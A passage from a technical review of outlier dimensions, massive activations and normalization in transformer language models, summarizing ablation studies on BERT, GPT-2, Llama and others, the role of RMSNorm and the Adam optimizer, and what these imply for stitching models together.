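The first studies looked at BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders: models that read text in both directions and learn by filling in hidden words. These models normalize after each addition, so the normalized vector, with gains and offsets applied, becomes the new residual vector. Since the gains and offsets are the same for every token, an extreme gain or offset can make its coordinate stand out throughout the text.

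Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran thousands of sentences through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. In BERT, coordinate 557 was the lowest entry in 96.6 percent of 3.68 million token vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 was the highest entry in every vector, and coordinate 77 was the lowest in 88 percent of them.

The same coordinates stood out in the position embeddings, the vectors these models add to the input to mark each token's place in the text. In BERT, only the first position's embedding had the outlier, but after the first normalization it appeared at every token. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the LayerNorm weights. In the first three layers, coordinate 557 has the largest gain in the normalization that follows attention.

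To test the link with position, they trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position embeddings and one without. Only the model with position embeddings developed an outlier, at coordinate 81. However, the other model could not tell what order the words came in, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the first. A model that learned so little might lack outliers for other reasons. Position embeddings also can't be a general requirement for outliers, because Llama 2 models have outlier dimensions but encode position by rotating queries and keys.

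Kovaleva and colleagues tested the effect of removing the outlier dimensions, which were coordinates 308 and 381 in their copy of BERT-base. They set the gain and offset of both coordinates to zero in the final LayerNorm of all 12 layers, changing 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. Luo and colleagues give a different coordinate number for BERT-base, probably because copies from different sources have outliers in different places. For RoBERTa, both papers identify coordinates 77 and 588.

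Disabling the outliers raised the loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53 in BERT-base and from 1.99 to 7.85 in RoBERTa-base. Disabling random pairs of coordinates instead gave losses of 2.31 and 2.00, averaged over 1,000 draws. On language tasks for which BERT had received extra training, disabling the outliers lowered scores by 44.1 points for judging sentence similarity and 27.9 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling random pairs lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on any task.

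The damage was greatest when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the same coordinate in every layer, so extreme weights alone do not explain it. When they disabled the 24 largest gains in BERT-base, wherever they were, along with the matching offsets, the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest offsets and their gains raised it to 3.42.

In GPT-2, which normalizes before each block, zeroing the feed-forward output weights for one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but zeroing them for six coordinates at once increased perplexity more than 300-fold.

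### The link to word frequency

Puccetti and colleagues repeated the BERT and RoBERTa experiments and looked for a cause in the training data. They found that the size of an outlier dimension's value at a given token correlated with how often that token occurred in training. The correlation was much weaker for random dimensions.

The two outlier dimensions of BERT-base behaved differently. For coordinate 381, the correlation was highest in the middle layers, where disabling the coordinate also did the most harm. For coordinate 308, the correlation was highest in the first layers, but disabling the coordinate harmed word prediction most near the end of the network.

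The outliers also affected attention. BERT places a marker at the end of each sentence, and many heads attend strongly to this marker and to punctuation, which act much like attention sinks. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outlier dimensions, this pattern disappeared from the tenth layer in a test sentence. Across 1,500 texts, tokens with large values in these dimensions tended to receive more attention.

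To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. They trained two on ordinary text, one with frequent sentence markers and the other with infrequent ones. For the third, they replaced many common words with rare ones. The first two models developed a damaging outlier at coordinate 378, and disabling it reduced accuracy from 79.6 to 66.9 percent in one and from 79.2 to 47.4 percent in the other. The third developed outliers at other coordinates, and disabling the more damaging one reduced accuracy only from 76.8 to 74.4 percent.

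This supports the frequency explanation, but the replacements also made the text less coherent and the model worse, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the weaker effect. Their results for an image model are also hard to explain in terms of words, because that model reads patches of images and has no vocabulary. Disabling two of its outlier dimensions reduced its accuracy on a test with 100 categories from 92.5 to 84.9 percent.

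### How last-layer outliers favour frequent words

Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and examined the vector from which it predicted the next token. The models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in this layer, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers.

Zeroing the 12 outlier dimensions of Llama 3 8B reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2 to 41.8 percent. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, zeroing 38 coordinates reduced accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2 percent. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent in any model.

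They then kept only the outlier dimensions. With these 36 of its 5,120 dimensions, Pythia-12B still predicted 4.7 percent of tokens correctly, compared with less than 0.1 percent with 36 random dimensions. With the outlier dimensions, it predicted only 195 different tokens across all passages, most often "the" and "a".

The reason lies in the unembedding matrix, the model's final scoring matrix, which has one row for each token. If x is the final vector and uₜ is the row for token t, the score of t is

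zₜ = Σ uₜᵢxᵢ over the outlier dimensions + Σ uₜᵢxᵢ over all other coordinates

In Pythia-12B, the first sum adds about 5 to the score of "the". Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, so this raises the odds of "the" about 150-fold relative to a token whose score the first sum doesn't change.

The outlier dimensions work like a fixed bonus for frequent words, which the rest of the vector has to outweigh when a rarer word fits better. Macocco and colleagues checked passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States" and found that the outlier dimensions still pushed towards "the" as strongly as ever. The model predicted "States" because the other coordinates gave it an even higher score. The same was true of other words that the outlier dimensions don't favour.

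After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often, but it had only one outlier dimension. By step 4,000 it had 38, and disabling them began to reduce accuracy slightly. The effect grew as training continued.

Only five of the eight models fit this description. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions cancelled out, and zeroing them reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In the 12-billion-parameter StableLM model, zeroing them reduced accuracy from 49.4 to 30.2 percent, but the dimensions did not favour any particular token.

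*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives some independent evidence that frequent words play a special role. Filtering out certain directions of the unembedding matrix changed the scores of frequent tokens much more than those of rare or random tokens. Each of these directions can combine many coordinates, so the result doesn't confirm the role of individual outlier dimensions.

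BERT showed the opposite effect, predicting frequent words more often after Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. Where each team intervened could also matter. Macocco and colleagues changed only the final vector, while Puccetti and colleagues disabled the coordinates in every layer, which may have damaged BERT so much that it defaulted to common words.

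### Can they be discarded as noise?

Some findings support treating outlier dimensions as noise. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few large coordinates dominate common similarity scores. Luo and colleagues found that zeroing the outliers in BERT's finished vectors slightly improved accuracy, from 67.5 to 68.4 percent, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Zeroing them made no difference on three tasks where a classifier learned from the vectors. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's outliers before fine-tuning it on language tasks and found that the model mostly recovered, losing at most 2.9 points on any task.

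In these cases, whatever used the vectors either did not depend on the outliers or could be trained to work without them. The model's own later layers and the upper layers of the receiving model in a stitch can't adapt this way without more training. The large losses in BERT, RoBERTa and the bigger language models suggest that a stitch has to supply the outlier dimensions that those layers depend on.

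The model may not need precise values in its outlier dimensions. Dettmers and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues, and Macocco and colleagues all disabled outliers by setting values or weights to zero, which removes both the average value and the variation around it. Replacing outlier dimensions with their averages would show whether the model needs the variation or only the average. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the average was enough for massive activations.

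Outlier dimensions may also be roughly constant, at least in part. Dettmers and colleagues found that almost all of them were either always positive or always negative, and their push towards frequent words in Pythia-12B was nearly constant. If the average value is enough, the fixed vector c in an affine map can supply it, because outlier dimensions, unlike massive activations, are large at nearly every token. However, the correlation with word frequency in BERT means that some of the variation carries information about the token, which a fixed vector can't supply.

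### The count depends on where one measures

Raman and colleagues counted outlier dimensions at different points inside a layer. In LLaMA-13B, the number rose sharply as the vectors passed through the first normalization, and the increase came from the gains. Dividing by the vector's typical size added no outlier dimensions, which fits the formula, since division scales all coordinates of a token equally. Replacing the gains at the affected coordinates with zero or the average gain reduced the number of outliers.

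The extreme gains are important to the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing gains more than 4 standard deviations from the mean with the average raised perplexity from 7.8 to 11.4, while changing the same number of randomly chosen gains raised it to 7.9. With a cut-off of 2 standard deviations, perplexity rose to 61.9 for the extreme gains and 8.0 for the randomly chosen ones.

Counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers use the same threshold. Dettmers and colleagues mostly measured vectors after normalization, where the typical size is 1 before the gains are applied. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the same threshold of 6 to the residual stream itself. In LLaMA2-7B, the median magnitude there is about 0.2, so a value of 6 is about 30 times the median.

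Outliers that come only from the gains do not affect a stitch between pre-norm models, because the stitch passes on the unnormalized vector and the receiving model applies its own gains.

The sources of last-layer outliers differ between models. Macocco and colleagues measured these outliers after the final normalization and compared them with the model's weights. In Pythia-12B, both the last feed-forward block and the final normalization's gains and offsets seem to enlarge them. In Llama 3 8B, only the feed-forward block does, so the outliers are in the residual stream itself. If a stitch enters the receiving model before that block, the block can still produce these values.

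## What does normalization do to a vector with a few very large coordinates?

RMSNorm divides every coordinate of a vector by r, the vector's root mean square. An error in one large coordinate therefore changes every other coordinate that the next block receives.

### One divisor for every coordinate

Suppose a vector has d coordinates, one of size M and the rest of size 1, and all gains are 1. Its root mean square is then r ≈ √(1 + M²/d). Normalization divides each coordinate by r, so the ordinary coordinates end up with size 1/r and the large one with size M/r. For d = 4,096, this gives the following values.

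| Large coordinate M | Divisor r | Ordinary coordinates after normalization | Large coordinate after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 60 | 1.37 | 0.730 | 43.8 |
| 72 | 1.51 | 0.664 | 47.8 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 63.9 |
| 2,000 | 31.3 | 0.032 | 64.0 |

When M = √d, or 64 at this width, the large coordinate contributes as much to r as all the others together. When M is far larger, the normalized values of the ordinary coordinates shrink in proportion to 1/M, while that of the large one approaches but never exceeds 64. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that this limit of √d holds for any vector.

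Suppose a spike token should have a spike of 2,000 but a stitch produces only 1,000. After normalization, the spike is still about 64. The ordinary coordinates double from 0.032 to 0.064, but they remain so small that the vector's direction changes by less than 2 degrees. If the stitch produces no spike, the ordinary coordinates are about 1 after normalization, which is 31 times too large. The direction then changes by 88 degrees, and the next block receives what looks like an ordinary token.

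This tolerance has two limits. First, most models have several spike coordinates, and the vector's direction depends on the ratio between them. Halving both spikes in LLaMA2-7B (2,622 and 1,547) would hardly change the direction, but halving only the larger one would turn the vector by 19 degrees. Second, the step-down block reads almost the same normalized vector whether the spike is 1,000 or 2,000, so it should write about −2,000 in both cases. If the spike was only 1,000, about −1,000 would remain in the stream.

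The same relative error does more damage in an outlier dimension than in a spike. If the dimension's true value is 60 and the stitch produces 72, normalization shrinks every ordinary coordinate by about 9 percent, and the vector's direction changes by 5 degrees. The same 20 percent error in a spike of 2,000 changes the direction by only 0.3 degrees, although losing the spike entirely would still distort the token. Outlier dimensions are also large at most tokens, so an error in one would affect most of the text.

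In real models, normalization makes vector lengths much more even. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports measurements from seven models run on a million tokens of Wikipedia text. In Llama-2-7B, residual vectors had an average length of 44 and a maximum of 3,288. After the normalization before attention, the average was 26 and the maximum 38.

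The shared divisor also matters when no coordinate is extreme. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, estimated how much each attention head in GPT-2 small contributes directly to the score of the correct next token. When they ignored each head's influence on the final divisor, their estimates were off by 49 percent of the average true effect.

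### What the gains change

The gains multiply the coordinates after the division, so they don't affect r. If a large coordinate has a very small gain, the block reads almost nothing from it directly, but the coordinate still shrinks all the others through r.

Qiu and colleagues found such a case in a model with 24.6 billion parameters. Coordinate 304 was large at every token, and its gain was as low as 0.004, while most other gains were close to 1. In the example above, division reduces an outlier of 60 to 43.8, and a gain of 0.004 then reduces it to 0.18, a quarter of the size of an ordinary coordinate. So a coordinate's raw size can greatly overstate its size in the block's input.

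Spike coordinates can have small gains too. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found a coordinate in LLaMA-2 7B whose gain is near zero before every attention and feed-forward block. They describe it as entry 7 of the group starting at coordinate 1408. If they count from zero, this is coordinate 1415, one of the two spike coordinates that Sun, Chen and colleagues identified in that model.

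A small gain on a spike coordinate can leave a normalized spike token with no large entries. A spike of 2,000 outweighs all the other coordinates together only if its gain is above about 0.03. Below that, everything the block reads from the token is small. This could help explain why Gu and colleagues found such short keys and values at the first token of LLaMA3-8B.

Gains also change the direction of ordinary vectors. Dividing by r only rescales a vector, so any rotation by RMSNorm comes from the gains. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured an average rotation of 20 degrees before attention blocks and 25 degrees before feed-forward blocks. Gains can also enlarge coordinates, as Raman and colleagues found in LLaMA-13B.

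### Do models use large coordinates to set the scale?

A coordinate that is very large but has a tiny gain affects the block mainly through r. When this outlier grows, the other coordinates reach the block scaled down. Qiu and colleagues propose that this is the outlier's function, and call the effect outlier-driven rescaling.

They support the idea with a bound. Let ρ be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, and let ε be its gain divided by the largest gain, g_max. Then

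root mean square of the output ≤ g_max · √(1 − ρ² + ε²ρ²)

When ε is close to zero, the limit falls as the outlier's share of the vector grows. In the example, an outlier of 60 gives a ρ² of 0.47 and a limit of 0.73, which matches the size of the ordinary coordinates in the table.

To test the hypothesis, they trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and varied the design.

| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
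|---|---|---|
| Standard model with RMSNorm | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| DyT instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Residual stream clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't rescale the others. With DyT, the outliers almost disappeared, but the loss was much higher. Part of this gap may be due to DyT's lower learning rate. It diverged at 0.001 and needed 0.0005, compared with 0.0043 for the standard model.

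Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result with the same kind of function. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 10.0, compared with 10.1 for RMSNorm. They used a learning rate of 0.0003 for both, so rescaling may matter mostly when the learning rate is high.

Clipping keeps the normalization but limits the size of the outliers. In the standard model, training diverged when Qiu and colleagues clipped at 100 or lower. They repeated the test with gated attention, which multiplies attention outputs by learned factors that depend on the token. This gives heads another way to contribute almost nothing, so massive activations and sinks become weaker and mostly outlier dimensions remain. Clipping at 10 then raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the instability in the standard model therefore seems to come from disrupting massive activations and sinks, not outlier dimensions.

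The last two designs give the model other ways to rescale. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before RMSNorm computes r, so a coordinate of moderate size can still have a large effect on r. The trained model did this with coordinate 1326, which had a factor of 7.19 before normalization and a gain of only 0.06 after it.

GatedNorm multiplies the normalized vector by factors between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from that vector. With GatedNorm, the most extreme gain was 0.73 instead of 0.004. A simpler gate with a single factor for the whole vector reduced the outlier dimensions about as much but did not improve the loss. That reduction is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because a single factor can only rescale the vector.

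PreAffine and GatedNorm reduce loss only slightly. When Srivastava and Kanan trained models of 58 and 134 million parameters with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was as high as 0.016, several times the improvement from either method. Larger models may vary less between seeds. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, but more than a third of this gain came from one mathematics test.

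Qiu's conference talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, describes outliers as "essential mechanisms" for rescaling. The experiments support the claim that outlier dimensions help with rescaling, but "essential" is too strong, since models with PreAffine or GatedNorm performed at least as well with much smaller outliers. Qiu and colleagues also leave open why models need rescaling.

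If the hypothesis is right, replacing an outlier dimension with its average would also remove the differences between tokens that determine how strongly each block reads the rest of the vector.

### Growth with depth

Residual vectors also tend to get longer as a whole, because each block adds to the stream. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes them almost five times as long.

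One possible reason is that old information is hard to delete. A block can cancel a component exactly only by writing its negative at the same size, but normalization has removed the size from the block's input. Writing new information at a larger size is easier. The first token is an exception because its vector is so predictable that later blocks can cancel its large entries, as the step-down blocks do.

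As the vector grows, an update of a given length turns it less. An update of length 10 at a right angle to a vector of length 20 turns it by 27 degrees, but a vector of length 200 by only 3 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes pre-norm as an implicit inhibitor because a layer can compute a substantial update that has little effect. *DepthBench* (2026) lists two common names for the weakening of later layers, the "curse of depth" and "Pre-LN dilution".

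Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual vector in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. The relative size was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes them.

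Srivastava and Kanan argue that the growth of residual vectors is not a defect. In 16 models, they found that the gains of the feed-forward blocks mostly grew with depth, though Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B showed no clear trend. They then designed LayerRoPE, which adjusts what each block reads and writes according to its depth. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, LayerRoPE's final residual stream had four times the variance of the pre-norm version's, but its loss was lower, at 2.51 compared with 2.65. A model can therefore perform well with long residual vectors, although LayerRoPE changes too much at once to show that the extra length helps.

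*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes large values in pre-norm models as nearly harmless in the forward computation but consequential in the backward one, which computes how to adjust the weights during training. Large values make a vector long, and the derivative of RMSNorm is inversely proportional to the length of its input, so less of the training signal passes back through the block.

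A stitch can easily correct a difference in average vector length between models, because an affine map can include any constant factor. Gupta and colleagues measured average lengths of 12 in Llama-3-8B, 44 in Llama-2-7B and 812 in GPT-Neo 1.3B.

### What LayerNorm's mean subtraction changes

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) shows that when LayerNorm subtracts the mean, it removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm then scales the rest to length √d, just as RMSNorm scales the whole vector.

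Subtracting the mean makes little difference to an outlier dimension, because an outlier of 60 among 4,096 coordinates raises the mean by only 0.015. A spike of 2,000 raises it by 0.49, which is noticeable next to ordinary coordinates of size 1. The spike still dominates after either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, but if half of the ordinary coordinates are 1 and half are −1, LayerNorm turns them into about 0.016 and −0.048, while RMSNorm turns them into 0.032 and −0.032.

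In practice, subtracting the mean usually changes a residual vector little. Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between residual vectors and the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In six of their seven models, including the two Llama models, which don't subtract the mean, the average angle was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the average was 101 degrees, but at that angle subtracting the mean still removes only about 4 percent of the squared length.

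A stitch into a LayerNorm model can therefore get the mean of the coordinates wrong without affecting the output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before every block. The mistake still adds to the reconstruction error. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the same mistake can affect the output of an RMSNorm model.

### Where the normalization sits

The position of the normalization step decides how large the residual vectors can become.

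| Design | Update | Size of the residual vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | h + F(Norm(h)) | No fixed limit |
| Post-norm | Norm(h + F(h)) | Reset after every block |
| Peri-norm, or sandwich normalization | h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Limited growth at each block |
| OLMo 2 | h + Norm(F(h)) | Limited growth at each block |

Post-norm controls the scale but is hard to train. In Srivastava and Kanan's experiments, post-norm models with 554 million parameters collapsed unless the learning rate was very low, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters failed to converge. *SiameseNorm* (2026) attributes this to repeated normalization on the main path, which can make the training signal vanish or explode in deep models.

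Peri-norm normalizes each block's output as well as its input. Before the gains are applied, the output has length √d, so at a width of 4,096 a block can add at most 64 to any coordinate. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the variance of the residual vector grows by a roughly constant amount per block. This estimate assumes that the updates are unrelated. If they all point in the same direction, the length grows by a constant amount per block and the variance grows quadratically with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a quadratic limit for peri-norm and shows that pre-norm has no limit.

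The extra normalization doesn't seem to harm the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9.8 with it and 10.1 without it, and it also made the massive activations smaller.

Adding normalization elsewhere can have the opposite effect. *SiameseNorm* reports that normalizing the token vectors before the first block of a pre-norm model increased their length from about 2 to 45. Perplexity worsened by 0.4, possibly because the early blocks could no longer change such long vectors much. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* examines a version of LLaMA-3.2-1B in which layers read a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. It traces this model's stronger sinks and larger outliers to a combination of two normalization steps.

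An error in a stitch would have a different effect in OLMo 2, because its blocks take the stream as input without normalizing it first. A coordinate that is too large therefore does not shrink the others at the input. But the block also receives the error at full size, and the overall length of the vector affects the computation directly.

### Models that run without LayerNorm

Researchers have also removed the division from models that were trained with it. Heimersheim (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, using 500 million tokens of further training. The loss rose by about 0.05.

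Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, which made the layer an affine map. Removing all the LayerNorms at once ruined the model, so they removed them one at a time and trained the model for a while after each removal. They also added a loss term that penalized differences in length between the vectors of different tokens.

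On a filtered text collection, the models without LayerNorm had final losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than those of the original models. On the unfiltered collection, the largest model without LayerNorm failed badly on a very small share of texts, which raised its average loss to 130. Longer training did not close the gap with models that kept LayerNorm and received the same further training.

In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in all layers. The researchers saw this change even in runs without the additional training term. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55 percent with LayerNorm to 45 percent without it, which fits Li's finding that the sink in GPT-2 small does not depend on its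 largest coordinates.

The models without LayerNorm were overconfident for a reason that resembles outlier-driven rescaling. The last feed-forward block of GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", hidden units that add nearly the same amount to the score of every token in the vocabulary. This alone would not change the probabilities, but the units' output also makes the final vector longer, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it and the scores move closer together. When Baroni and colleagues fixed the three strongest of these units at their average values, the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium increased, while the loss of the version without LayerNorm did not change.

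These results show that GPT-2 can learn to work without a divisor that depends on the token, but not that it could have been trained that way from the start. They are therefore compatible with the view that rescaling mainly helps training. The models would also be useful for testing stitches. If the same errors in large coordinates did much less harm in GPT-2 without LayerNorm than in the original, most of the harm in the original would come from the divisor.

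## Why does each model have its own large coordinates, and can they be trained away?

The large coordinates are in different places in different models. Li found the three largest at 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2 small, at 130, 357 and 966 in Pythia-410m, and at 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama-3-8B. Even among Llama-3-8B, LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which all have 4,096 coordinates, no two models share a spike coordinate.

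Having large coordinates at different indices does not by itself prevent two models from being stitched together, because an affine map can reorder coordinates. But models also differ in the size of their massive activations and in which layers have them.

### How large the values get

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families and recorded each model's largest activation. The peaks ranged from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. In 22 of the models, the peak was in the residual stream.

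Twenty models had at least one entry that met the definition of a massive activation from Sun, Chen and colleagues. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not, even though its peak was 7,968, because that was only about 570 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector (13.9). Three Qwen3.5 models did not meet it because their activations were small overall.

Larger models usually had higher peaks than smaller ones from the same family, but the differences between generations were often greater. Among Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the peak rose from 13,248 in Qwen2.5 to 17,664 in Qwen3, then fell to 956 in Qwen3.5. Gemma's peak rose from about 158,000 in Gemma 2 27B to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B.

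A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Chen, Tian and colleagues found much lower activation peaks in two of these models than in ordinary "dense" models of similar total size. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 1,512, while the dense Qwen3-32B peaked at 35,328, about 23 times as high. In a similar pair of Qwen3.5 models, the dense model's peak was 14 times as high.

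Two pairs of models from one developer are weak evidence, and the paired models may also differ in their training. Other mixture-of-experts models have high peaks, so dividing up the feed-forward blocks does not reliably prevent massive activations. GPT-OSS-20B reached about 43,000 in the same survey, and the spikes in Mixtral-8x7B are larger than those in LLaMA2-7B.

### Spikes that come and go

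Some recent hybrid models replace most of their full-attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it token by token instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that massive activations follow a different pattern across the layers of these hybrids. In an ordinary transformer, they appear early and stay until near the end. In a hybrid with one full-attention layer in every twelve, they rise just before each full-attention layer and mostly fade afterwards.

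The researchers tested ten hybrids, with five kinds of linear attention at two sizes each. In each text, they took the token that received the most attention and tracked its largest entry through the linear layers leading up to each full-attention layer. In at least 99.4 percent of cases, the entry peaked in the last of those linear layers.

The spike fades less between full-attention layers when those layers are more frequent. In 1.3-billion-parameter models built on Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, the spike kept about 18 percent of its height when one layer in twelve used full attention and 78 percent when one in three did. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters.

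Su and colleagues also trained 24-layer models with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. The spike moved with that layer, which is good evidence that it serves full attention. When they deleted the four largest coordinates at the input of every full-attention layer, average benchmark accuracy fell by 22 to 64 percent of its original value, depending on the model.

A stitch between a hybrid and an ordinary transformer would therefore have to create or remove spikes, depending on the exact layer.

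### Do fine-tuned models keep their parent's spikes?

Fine-tuning seems to leave the spikes mostly unchanged. Chen, Tian and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In the middle layers, where the spikes are high and stable, the peaks changed by at most about 0.5 percent. The late layers changed more, and in the 32-billion-parameter model the overall peak fell from 30,848 to 22,144. Su and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Kimi Linear, a hybrid model, have spikes in closely matching layers.

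If a tuned model inherits the hidden units that write the spikes, it should have the same spike coordinates. These comparisons support that only indirectly, because they cover the spikes' sizes and layers, not their coordinates. One could check directly by running the same text through both versions and listing the coordinates of the largest entries. If the coordinates match, a successful stitch between two versions of one model would be weak evidence about stitching unrelated models.

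### Why the equations favour no coordinate

The transformer's equations do not explain why large values are concentrated in single coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues proved that rotated versions of the stream can give the same outputs. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out that if training did not favor any of these equivalent versions, a large feature would point in a random direction. Each coordinate would then hold about 1/√d of the feature's length, where d is the width of the stream. At a width of 4,096, a feature of length 2,000 would add only about 31 to a typical coordinate.

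To measure how far a model departs from this expectation, they used the kurtosis of a token's vector:

kurtosis = mean of (hᵢ − m)⁴ / (mean of (hᵢ − m)²)²

Here m is the mean of the entries. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, while a vector with one dominant coordinate has a kurtosis close to d. The researchers trained a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. Its activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached values above 6.

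They first suspected LayerNorm, because it has a separate gain for each coordinate and subtracts the mean. When they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, the model performed equally well, but the kurtosis of its activations was at least as high.

Rounding error seems unlikely to explain the large coordinates. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model, which mixes its coordinates, hardly changed its loss.

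Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. Both learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. In one model, all blocks used the same rotation, and large values still appeared in the coordinates that the blocks worked in. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, and the large values almost disappeared. So large values form in the coordinates that the weight matrices use, mainly when many blocks share those coordinates.

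### How Adam singles out coordinates

This left the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, as the main suspect. Plain gradient descent changes each weight w in proportion to its gradient g, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam, which most language models are trained with, also divides by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients:

Gradient descent: w ← w − η · g

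Adam: w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of g and g², and ε is a tiny constant.

Unlike gradient descent, Adam takes steps that depend on the choice of coordinates, because it rescales each weight separately. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 0.1. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, since it divides each gradient by its own size. But if we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, take Adam's first step there, and rotate back, only the first weight changes.

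In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale them. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, although the model trained with gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

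They call the result conclusive. It is strong evidence for that model, because the two versions had the same loss, but the model is tiny. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues describe earlier work on a toy task in which switching from Adam to gradient descent removed the massive activations but not the attention sink. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that randomly rotating all the weights of GPT-2 together slowed training with Adam by 16 percent. Elhage and colleagues saw no such slowdown, probably because they rotated the vectors and left the weights in their usual coordinates.

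It is unclear how Adam's rescaling produces large coordinates. Low kurtosis doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to stitch, because kurtosis measures how unevenly a vector's length is spread over its coordinates, not how long the vector is. If a first token's vector were very long but evenly spread, its kurtosis would be about 3, yet RMSNorm would shrink everything else in it just as much as if a few coordinates held most of the length.

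Adam's update rule does not depend on a coordinate's number either. If the coordinates of the starting weights are renumbered, training produces the same model, renumbered in the same way. The starting weights are random, so every coordinate has the same chance of becoming a spike coordinate. Two unrelated models with 4,096 coordinates and three spike coordinates each have about a 0.2 percent chance of sharing at least one.

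By the same argument, models with the same starting weights and similar training data could end up with the same large coordinates. This fits an experiment by Puccetti and colleagues, in which two such BERT models developed an outlier at the same coordinate.

### How spikes grow during training

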